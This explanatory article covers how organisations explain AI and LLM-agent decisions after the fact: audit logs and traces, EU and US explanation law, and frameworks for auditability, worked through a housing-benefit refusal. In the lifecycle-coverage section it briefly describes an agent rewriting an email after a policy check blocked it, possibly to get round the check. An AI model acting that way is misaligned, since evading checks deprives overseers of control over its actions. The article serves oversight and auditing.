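# Explaining AI decisions after the fact: audit logs, cited sources and named human owners

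## What it means to explain an automated decision after it has been made

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an organisation that software makes, or that a human makes based on software's output. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of computers approving loans, picking taxpayers for audit and granting or refusing visas. Once such a decision has taken effect, the person affected, a manager, an auditor or a court may ask why it came out as it did, and they often want different things from the answer.

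To prepare for these questions, organisations keep audit logs, which are chronological records of events that let someone else check later what the system did. They also record the requests the software sent to other software, link decisions to passages in policy documents, and name a person responsible for the system. How well these measures explain a decision depends on the kind of explanation the questioner needs and on how the system works.

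### How an LLM agent reaches a decision

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and, by itself, can only produce text, including instructions to other software. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, so it can also take actions. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as query a database or send a payment. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its input, runs the tool calls and stores the agent's memory.

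In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, its instructions and whatever has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call or a final answer. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the text for the next turn. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is the observation it gets back. The linked records of one run, from the request to the outcome, form a trace.

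The harness can save everything that passes between it and the model, but it cannot save a record that a person could read of how the model computed each output from its input.

### Four things people ask for when they ask why

Suppose a housing office uses an agent to assess claims for housing benefit. For one claimant, the agent calls a payroll tool, which returns a monthly income of €2,140. Section 4.2 of the office's policy manual, version 7, sets the limit at €2,000. The agent drafts a refusal and a caseworker approves it within seconds. But Section 4.2 also requires income evidence no older than 60 days. The payroll record was four months old, and the claimant now earns €1,620 a month.

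When the claimant asks why, the question has at least four possible meanings.

| Sense | Definition | In the housing-benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | An account of what happened, in order, drawn from records | The payroll tool returned €2,140, the agent drafted a refusal, a caseworker approved it |
| Justification | The rule and the facts that would make a decision right, whether or not they caused it | There is none: the evidence was too old and the current income is under the limit |
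| Causal explanation | An account of which inputs or internal steps made the system decide as it did | Probably the old income figure, though only a test could confirm it |
| Answerability | The duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences | Unsettled: it could fall on the caseworker, the office or both |

Here the office may be able to reconstruct its decision completely and still be unable to justify it. The reverse also happens. Suppose a second claimant earns €2,300, as last week's payslip shows, and the office refuses the claim but later loses its records of the decision. Anyone with the manual and the payslip can show that the refusal was right, but nobody can say how the office reached it.

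If the agent had refused that second claimant because it mixed up two files, the rule and the facts would still support the refusal, but they would not have caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinction for human action, between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of a person who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice was a reason not to jump, but it had no influence on the jumper's decision.

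Legal writers draw the line between explanation and justification differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, defines an explanation as identifying the main factors behind a decision, and a justification as also stating why the decision was right and just. By that definition, every justification contains an explanation. The mixed-up files are a reason to keep the two separate, because the office could send the second claimant a letter citing section 4.2 that is correct in every line but unrelated to what happened in the agent. Researchers call the match between the stated reason and the actual reason faithfulness, and it needs its own tests.

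Someone can also know what causes the agent to refuse claims without being able to reconstruct a particular decision. An engineer who has the agent but none of the logs could run it on a thousand made-up claims that differ only in income, and find that refusals begin just above €2,000. This would show how the agent behaves in general, but not which income figure it received when it refused this claimant, and it would not oblige anyone to pay what the office owes.

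That duty belongs to answerability, which is a relation between parties rather than a piece of information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys definitions of accountability from several disciplines and reports a common division into three phases. In the information phase, one party gives an account of what it did. In the debate phase, the other party questions the account and the first defends it. In the judgment phase, the other party decides what should follow, which can mean correcting the error, compensating the person harmed, sanctioning whoever was responsible, or guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. The housing office would correct its error by paying the benefit. To guarantee that the failure will not recur, it might add a check to the harness that rejects payroll records older than 60 days.

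Records are mostly useful in the information phase. A director who apologises, pays the arrears and changes the procedure has answered for the refusal, even if every log is gone. The log may show that a caseworker approved the decision and when, but a caseworker who spent a few seconds on the file is unlikely to have reasons to give.

### Records made at the time and probes made afterwards

Evidence about a past decision comes either from records the system kept as it ran or from methods that probe the model later. The best-known of these methods produce feature-importance scores, which quantify how much each input contributed to an output. LIME makes small changes to the inputs to one decision, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP adds inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's contribution over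 the possible orders of adding them.

For a conventional scoring model in a housing office, either method could indicate that income counted for more than household size. Both methods take the input as given, so neither could show that the income figure was four months old. A record can show this if the payroll tool returned a date and the harness kept it.

Chaduvula and colleagues tried both kinds of evidence. On the simple task of sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT, importance rankings held fairly steady when they altered the text, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a linear classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network. For agents, they collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and had another LLM mark each trace against six criteria. On one of these, keeping a consistent picture of the situation, the agent failed in 53% of the unsuccessful runs and 19% of the successful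 ones.

They then trained a small statistical model to predict success from the six marks and ran SHAP on it. The SHAP scores ranked the criteria across all runs but could not locate the fault in any single run, whereas the traces could.

This experiment is a weak basis for comparing the two approaches, because the SHAP scores describe the small stand-in model, not the LLM. The percentages also imply that only 16 runs had the inconsistency and that 31 runs succeeded, while the paper's own tally lists 28 successes. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a trace can identify the step where an error occurred, but it doesn't establish why the model made the error there.

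Records, unlike probes, are available only if somebody decided in advance to keep them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes automated decisions in Medicaid, the US programme of health cover for people on low incomes. Workers interpreted what claimants told them and typed in their conclusions, but the software did not record the details behind those conclusions or who had drawn them. By the time of a hearing the facts were lost, and probing the software could not have recovered them.

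Keeping records also changes the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (2025) borrows the idea of "capture" from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations rearrange their activities so that computers can track them. The computer then holds a representation shaped by human choices about what to represent. If a log has a field for human approval, people will fill it in, so the housing caseworker's few seconds could appear there as a completed review.

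### From estate accounts to reviewable decisions

People checked records after the event long before computers existed. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on the work of Day and Klein, trace one root of accountability to the auditing of estates, where a steward managed the property and an auditor examined the accounts. Egyptian kingdoms and Greek city states had auditors who did the same for the state. Athens also required elected officials to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, and those who lost the vote could face trial. Auditors had a clear standard, which was whether the accounts were true and accurate, while members of the assembly could disagree about what counted as right. A log of an AI agent's tool calls is similar to the steward's accounts, and is more useful for establishing what the agent did than for judging whether it acted rightly.

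In computer science, the idea gained ground through data protection. Systems had protected privacy by blocking unauthorised access. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) recounts that Weitzner and colleagues proposed making leaks easy to trace instead, so that existing law could punish the misuse. Citron made a similar demand for public benefits systems. She called for audit trails that record the facts behind each decision, who entered them, and the rules the system actually applied at every small step. US agencies' systems had cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that these decisions were hard to challenge because no audit trail preserved the reason.

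Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that publishing a log of what a program did does not guarantee to outsiders that the log matches the program's real behaviour, unless they also have the source code, the inputs and the full operating environment. Privacy or trade secrecy often prevents them from getting these. They proposed instead that systems be designed from the start to prove procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules governed every case. The operator would have to fix the policy before knowing whom it would affect, and a reviewer should be able to reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs.

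Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. An office that announced it would accept payroll records of any age, and did so for everyone, would meet this standard. The scheme is also harder to apply to LLM agents, because a trained model's rule is learned from data rather than written in its code, as Kroll and colleagues had already observed of machine learning in general.

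*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) focuses on the data that reaches a program rather than on the program itself. Decision provenance means recording the inputs to a decision, where each came from, which organisations handled it, and what the decision led to. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty sensor's reading passes through several connected systems and causes harm far from its source. The four-month-old payroll record is a similar fault. Tracing the refusal back would lead to the payroll tool and whoever maintains it, as well as to the agent that used the figure without checking its date.

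*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) widens the scope again to include the organisation. It calls a decision process reviewable if people keep suitable records at every stage: when they commission the system, build the model, use it to make decisions and investigate the results. The approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right outcome. A decision-maker must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. A reviewer could fault the housing refusal for relying on incorrect facts without knowing how the model works internally.

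Cobbe and colleagues ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will review them. They do not recommend recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters just as secrecy can.

This approach can fail to explain why an LLM agent made a wrong decision. Suppose the payroll tool had returned a current figure of €1,620 and the agent had section 4.2 in its context, but it refused the claim anyway. The records would contain sound inputs, the right rule and a wrong answer. A reviewer could overturn the refusal, but would have to look elsewhere for its cause.

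*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the same concern with process to LLMs. It describes an audit trail that links technical events, such as a new model version going live, to the people who approved them and the conditions those people set. For the housing office, such a trail would show who authorised the agent to handle income checks and what evidence they had that it could do so.

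### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these three words interchangeably. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Auditable Agents* with the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential details. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

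In their terms, the goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for any violation. Auditability is a property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

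Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. Cranefield and Oren use the word more broadly, to include the debate and the remedy. In that sense, the director who pays the arrears without any records has done part of what accountability requires, but cannot tell whether the same fault will affect the next claimant.

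Auditability can also depend on one small detail. If the housing office stored the figure of €2,140 but not the date of the payroll record, an auditor could not tell from that log alone whether the refusal broke the 60-day rule.

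## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The law partly determines whether the housing office's failure to store a date matters, because it sets out what the office must tell the claimant. In the European Union, much of that obligation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

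Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask the controller (the organisation that decides how and why to use the data) for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the specific decision made about them. The EU's highest court ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about a cheap phone contract.

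### The €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer, CK, whom a mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the score had come about. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more, and Vienna's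 city council, which was supposed to enforce it, declined because it thought the company had already met its obligation.

CK took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

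The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK implied that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if a company could meet its obligation with incorrect information. It therefore asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know and whether she must be able to verify it.

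### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people use Article 22(3), which lets them give their point of view and contest an automated decision. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

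The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. In paragraph 59, the Court ruled that a controller cannot meet this requirement merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail. The controller also cannot claim that the process is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used that data.

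In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that for profiling such as CK's, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If her address had lowered her score, for example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell her what score she would have received at another address. The Court said only that a national court might accept this kind of explanation, so it is not compulsory and may not be enough in every case.

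The Court said CK could use her ordinary right of access to obtain the profile Dun & Bradstreet produced for the phone operator, if the company had never shown it to her. She was also entitled to an explanation of why the "actual" result differed from the one the company had told her about.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must be able to verify everything herself. If a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

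### Why a log is needed but is not enough

The judgment does not mention logs, but a full trace of the housing agent's run is a detailed description of all the steps, which paragraph 59 treats as an inadequate explanation. If the office sent the claimant the trace, she would have to find the one line about the payroll record herself.

The office still needs the trace, because it has to explain what it actually applied. Anyone with the policy manual and the claimant's file can write a plausible letter about a refusal, so someone has to check the letter against a record made at the time of the decision. CK could see that something was wrong because a very good credit standing doesn't fit with a refusal, but an inaccurate explanation that fits the outcome contains no such clue.

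If the agent had refused the second housing claimant because of the mixed-up files, a letter citing section 4.2 would be an explanation of that kind. It would fail the Court's test because it would describe a procedure the agent did not follow. The GDPR therefore requires more than a justification, and an office without records may be unable to meet that requirement even when its refusal was right.

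The rule on trade secrets also suggests that the claimant needs only a short letter, while the authority or court may need the trace behind it. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. If the office had bought its agent from a company that treats the agent's instructions as secret, the office still could not refuse to tell the claimant anything. It would have to submit the instructions to the authority or court, which would decide what the claimant may see.

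LLM agents raise a problem that CK's case did not, because Dun & Bradstreet had a calculation rule that an expert could ask it to disclose. The housing office can say which policy text the harness gave the model, which figure the payroll tool returned and what the model wrote next. It can only infer that the model compared the figure with the limit, though in this case the inference is strong. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse, so the office cannot stop at "the model decided", but the judgment leaves open how certain such an inference has to be. The approach in paragraph 62 may be the most practical for an LLM, because the office could rerun the agent with altered data without understanding the model's internal workings.

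### Decisions that a human approves

The GDPR right is clearest for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A caseworker approved the housing refusal, so the office might argue that a human made the decision. The Court's 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA* weakens that argument. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a credit agency had calculated a probability and left the lending decision to a bank. The Court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. A caseworker who approves a draft within seconds surely draws strongly on it, but if the caseworker spent twenty minutes examining the evidence and reached the same conclusion, the decision might fall outside Article 22.

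Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, covers more of these cases because it doesn't require the decision to be "solely" automated. It applies when an organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text.

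The right covers most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, and these appear to include assessing eligibility for housing benefit. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and the Act's preamble includes "social and housing assistance" among these, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* page shows. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that assesses someone's eligibility for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a human case handler. Even a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim can be high-risk.

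A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the claimant's age, can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the case handler must review those facts. This exemption is awkward for the housing refusal, where the only error was in a fact. If the agent had only fetched the €2,140 and left the caseworker to compare it with the limit, the system might have been exempt, and the same error would still have affected the claimant.

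Article 86 also might not cover someone in CK's position. The Commission's examples include a credit agency whose scores help another company decide whether to provide telecommunications services. But Article 86 concerns a decision "taken by the deployer". If the agency runs the system and the phone company takes the decision, the customer may have no claim under Article 86 against either. The *SCHUFA* judgment avoids this problem under the GDPR by treating the score as a decision.

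Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person with a GDPR right to an explanation would use that instead. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from CK's case should also apply to Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to help people exercise other rights. It also wants the explanation to contain enough for a person to spot a breach of the AI Act and complain about it. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and naturally reads it generously, but its first point is reasonable, because an account of the "main elements" of a decision would be of little use if those were not the elements that affected the outcome.

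### Whether Article 86 binds anyone yet

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include benefits and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

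The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission marks no amendment to it in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The logging rule, Article 12, is in the postponed part. If people can already use Article 86, they therefore have a right to an explanation before the Act requires deployers to keep the logs needed to support one.

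In practice, though, the right probably has little effect so far. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, has also been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027.

The transitional rule in Article 111, which the European Parliament and Council amended at the same time, is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was already in use before the Chapter III date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers any high-risk system in use in December 2026. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their systems into line. The housing claimant therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 today, and she might have to wait until 2030 if the office keeps the same agent without significant changes.

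The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this reading. It does not mention explanations among the rules starting in August 2026, and it gives December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules in Annex III. The reading is still uncertain because the timeline is only a summary, and because Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" when different sections of that chapter have different dates.

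Bulgarian courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In one case, which EU Law Radar lists as pending, two insurers are in dispute and an expert used software to prepare evidence. The Sofia court asks whether it can refer questions about provisions that do not yet apply, whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier, and whether the expert must explain the algorithm in full, down to elementary calculations. EU Law Radar comments that requiring a full explanation would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while not requiring one would let the software licence determine how much anyone can explain. CK's case suggests a middle course, because it requires an intelligible account for the person affected and lets a court examine the secret material.

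The same Sofia court had earlier sent questions in a case involving the telecoms company Yettel. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the questions include whether a consumer can demand the algorithm, whether a court can order a company to produce its source code, and whether a judge must carry out a human review.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

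The United States has a narrower and older requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit, or takes certain other steps against a customer, must give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on how this applies to algorithms. According to the mortgage-industry outlet DS News, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) still requires lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms to give the specific reasons, even if a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify. DS News reports that under the second circular (CFPB, 2023), lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulator's sample forms when none of them accurately describes what happened.

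The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Its withdrawal notice described its guidance as "non-binding" (CFPB, 2025). By that reasoning, withdrawing the circulars did not repeal anything. The Act still requires specific reasons, but a lender arguing for a looser reading no longer has to contend with the regulator's published position.

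US law requires a less informative explanation of a credit refusal than the one CK won under EU law. An adverse-action notice must identify what counted against the applicant, such as a recent missed payment, but need not describe the software's part in the decision. Such a notice would still have exposed the problem in CK's case sooner, because a very good credit standing cannot be a reason for refusing someone credit.

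### A lawful explanation of the housing refusal

Suppose the office writes to the first claimant: "We have refused your claim because your income is above the limit in section 4.2." This reason is specific and is probably the one the agent applied. A lender that sent a similar sentence might well satisfy US credit law, though that law does not cover housing benefit.

This explanation would be weak under the GDPR because the claimant could not tell which income figure the agent used or where it came from. A fuller explanation would need the following facts.

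| Fact | In this case | Why the claimant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used | A monthly income of €2,140 | The GDPR entitles her to know which of her data the system used |
| The source and date of the data | A payroll record, four months old at the time | Without the date she may not see why the figure is wrong |
| The rule applied | The €2,000 limit in section 4.2 of the manual, version 7 | It is part of the "procedure and principles actually applied" |
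| How the rule led to the result | The figure was €140 over the limit | It gives the specific reason for the refusal |
| What would have changed the result | Probably an income of €2,000 or less | The Court suggested this kind of explanation for profiling |
| The parts played by software and staff | The agent obtained the figure and drafted the refusal, and a caseworker approved it | Article 86 requires the system's role, once it binds the office |
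| How to contest the decision | The contact and procedure for a review by a person | The explanation exists mainly so that she can do this |

Some of these facts have a less direct legal basis than others. No provision in the GDPR specifically requires the office to give the date of a payroll record. That requirement follows from the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check that their data are correct. The right to contest a decision is also less direct against a public office than against a phone company. Article 22(3) guarantees it for automated decisions based on a contract or on consent. Where a law authorises the decision, as it probably would for housing benefit, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble says these should include an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision.

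The office should be careful with the statement about what would have changed the result. The manual implies that an income of €2,000 would have passed, but only a test could show that the agent would have accepted it. The office could also test whether the record's age mattered. If the agent refused the claim in the same way whether the record was four months or four days old, this would suggest it was ignoring the 60-day rule.

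Because the explanation must describe what the agent "actually applied", it can be accurate even if the decision was unlawful. Here the agent applied the income limit but apparently not the 60-day rule. It is unclear whether the office would have to point out this omission. But if the letter gives the date of the payroll record and quotes section 4.2 in full, the claimant can see the mistake herself and send a recent payslip showing €1,620. The caseworker writing such a letter would probably notice the mistake first.

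## What an audit log must record

Every audit log depends on someone deciding in advance what to record. The housing office's log can be used to check the 60-day rule only if someone chose, before the claimant applied, to have the harness save the date of each payroll record.

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. The 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, describes what a log entry can contain: the time of the event, the component or person that produced the entry, the type of event, the data itself, and how serious the event is. An entry for the housing claim might record that at 10:14 on 2 June the payroll tool returned a monthly income of €2,140 for a particular claimant.

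### Records that serve other purposes

Organisations already have debugging messages and monitoring dashboards, which resemble audit logs but would not help someone who wanted to know about one claimant. Debugging messages help programmers find faults, and one might record only that the payroll call succeeded in 212 milliseconds. A dashboard adds events together, so it might show that refusals rose by a tenth in a week. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can store prompts and tool names and still omit approvals, the kinds of data involved and who made the request.

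Model documentation has different gaps. In a model card, developers describe what a model can do, how they tested it and where it falls short. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents snapshots because people usually compile them for a particular release. Experiment trackers record the settings, data and code behind each training run, but often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

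The same software can produce all these records. The ISO/IEC draft lists debugging, monitoring and auditing among the purposes of logs, and the housing office could build its audit log from messages its programmers already collect. The office would have to add the facts that outsiders need but programmers don't, such as which caseworker approved the refusal.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and work back to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record against later changes. Each part requires a different property of the system, and these properties are the five dimensions of auditability.

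| Dimension | Part of the verdict | What the housing office's log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s, the action | The payroll lookup and the refusal, with the values each one used |
| Lifecycle coverage | c, the context | Failed lookups, retries and the approval step |
| Policy checkability | ν, comply or violate | Every fact on which section 4.2 depends |
| Responsibility attribution | r, who or what was responsible | The links between the office, the agent, the payroll tool and its supplier |
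| Evidence integrity | σ, the protection of the record | A way to detect later changes to the entries |

A log can show that an action happened without recording enough detail to reconstruct it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. The paper therefore uses two measures. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that left any record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive, averaged over the recorded actions.

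Suppose the housing refusal involved four relevant actions: looking up the income, retrieving section 4.2, drafting the refusal and approving it. Each action has four necessary fields, and the log contains all of them except the date of the payroll record. Coverage is 4/4, or 1, and fidelity is (3/4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.94. An office that judged its log by these scores alone would see little reason to change it, even though the log lacks the one fact that shows the refusal was wrong.

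Lifecycle coverage means recording the circumstances of an agent's actions, including failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent from sending an email. The agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get round the check.

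The old payroll record could have a similar cause. The payroll tool might have tried to fetch the current month's figure, received an error and fallen back on the last figure it had stored. If the log contained only the successful lookup, the auditor would never learn of the fallback.

The paper measures the share of phases a log covers and how much happened in the phases it misses, because a log that covers 90% of phases might have missed one step or a thousand. A harder problem is that when a log contains no retry, an auditor cannot tell whether no retry happened or the log missed one. The paper suggests marking the start and end of every phase, but leaves the problem open.

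Responsibility attribution requires recording the whole chain behind an action, from the person who requested it to the software that carried it out. Evidence integrity means that nobody could have altered the record unnoticed. The other four dimensions depend on it, because an auditor cannot rely on a payroll date that anyone with database access could have typed in last week.

Whether a system counts as auditable depends on which policies the organisation wants to check and what minimum scores it sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on which scores are good enough. They argue that five dimensions suffice because the verdict has five parts, so the argument is only as convincing as their choice of verdict.

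That verdict does not include why the model acted as it did. The paper deliberately covers actions such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and leaves out the model's internal states.

### How one missing field defeats a log

The housing office's log fails on policy checkability, and Proposition 1 in the paper gives the formal reason. It applies to structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". An auditor who checks such a rule π against a log L gets one of three results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

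Each rule has a set F of fields that it requires and a set S of steps whose records could help to decide it. The auditor needs every field in F to decide the rule. If any of these fields is missing from the records of every step in S, the auditor cannot decide the rule, so π(L) = ⊥.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it matters in practice because recording more events doesn't make up for missing information. A log with no payroll dates is useless for the 60-day rule, whether it has ten entries or ten million.

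For that rule, F contains the date of the decision and the date of the income evidence. Suppose the office refused the claim on 2 June because of a payroll record dated 2 February. With both dates, anyone can calculate that the record was 120 days old, so the result is "violate". Without the February date, the result is ⊥.

Every entry in the log would still have a timestamp, but the one on the payroll entry gives the time when the agent looked up the figure. An auditor who mistook it for the date of the record would conclude that the evidence was brand new.

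Suppose the office also requires a caseworker to approve every refusal. The auditor would then have three rules to check.

| Rule | Fields it requires | Result from a log without payroll dates |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if the recorded income is above €2,000 | The income figure, the limit in force, the outcome | Comply |
| Use income evidence no older than 60 days | The date of the evidence, the date of the decision | Undecidable |
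| Have a caseworker approve every refusal | The caseworker's identity, the time of approval | Comply |

An auditor who counted only violations would find none here and might pass the decision. The gap becomes visible only if the auditor reports undecidable rules separately.

When a rule has several conditions, it is safer to apply the proposition to each one separately. If section 4.2 also required evidence to come from an approved source, for example, a log showing an unapproved source would prove a violation even if it recorded no date.

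It also concerns only what the log contains. The auditor might well get the missing date by asking the payroll supplier. But the supplier may have corrected or deleted the record since June, so its current data may not match what the agent received.

Many important rules are not structural. The paper's example is a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A caseworker's duty to consider all the relevant evidence is similar. A log could show which documents the caseworker opened and for how long, but a person would have to judge whether that was enough.

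It is hard to say how often real logs lack the fields they need. Nian and colleagues use security faults as indirect evidence, reasoning that an agent with basic security gaps is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. Their scanning tool reported 617 faults in six open-source agent projects, and 64% of these involved tools that accept the model's output without checking it. But a later version of the tool reported 680 findings in another project, OpenClaw, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false positives. The count of 617 is therefore weak evidence about the six projects' security and even weaker evidence about their logs.

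### Records of the system's own history

A complete log of the housing refusal would describe only one run. An auditor may also need to know what system produced the refusal, because the office could switch to a new model, reword the agent's instructions or load version 8 of the policy manual. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose records these changes and who authorised them.

In one invented example, a bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages. Human loan officers keep the formal power to lend. A risk committee approves the underlying model and the data for fine-tuning, here further training on the bank's customer-service transcripts and mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, the standing text that the harness combines with each customer's question. They then connect the assistant to the bank's product catalogue and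 release it to some of the customers.

A customer might complain months after a bank's AI assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The bank would need to know which model version answered the customer, which prompt template and settings were active, who had approved that release, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. According to the paper, investigators in many organisations would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

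The audit trail puts these facts in one sequence. Software adds an entry when fine-tuning starts, when a test produces results, when a version goes live, when the release reaches more customers, and when someone changes a template or a setting. People record their decisions in the same sequence, including approvals, risk waivers (permission to depart from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose) and attestations, such as a statement that testing was complete. Each of these decision entries gives the person responsible, their reasons and what the decision covers.

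All entries share a few fields, including identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can find every entry about the mortgage assistant from around the date of the complaint. If these entries showed that the bank had approved BankGPT only for general questions, and that a manager had waived this limit two weeks before the customer used it, the bank would know to ask that manager first.

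This history should also include the retrieval index, the searchable store of documents from which a system draws text for the model. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to give version numbers to indexes, prompts, tool definitions and safety rules. If the housing office replaced version 7 of its manual with version 8, the agent would read different text even though its code had not changed. If the log recorded only "section 4.2", an auditor might later check the refusal against the wrong version.

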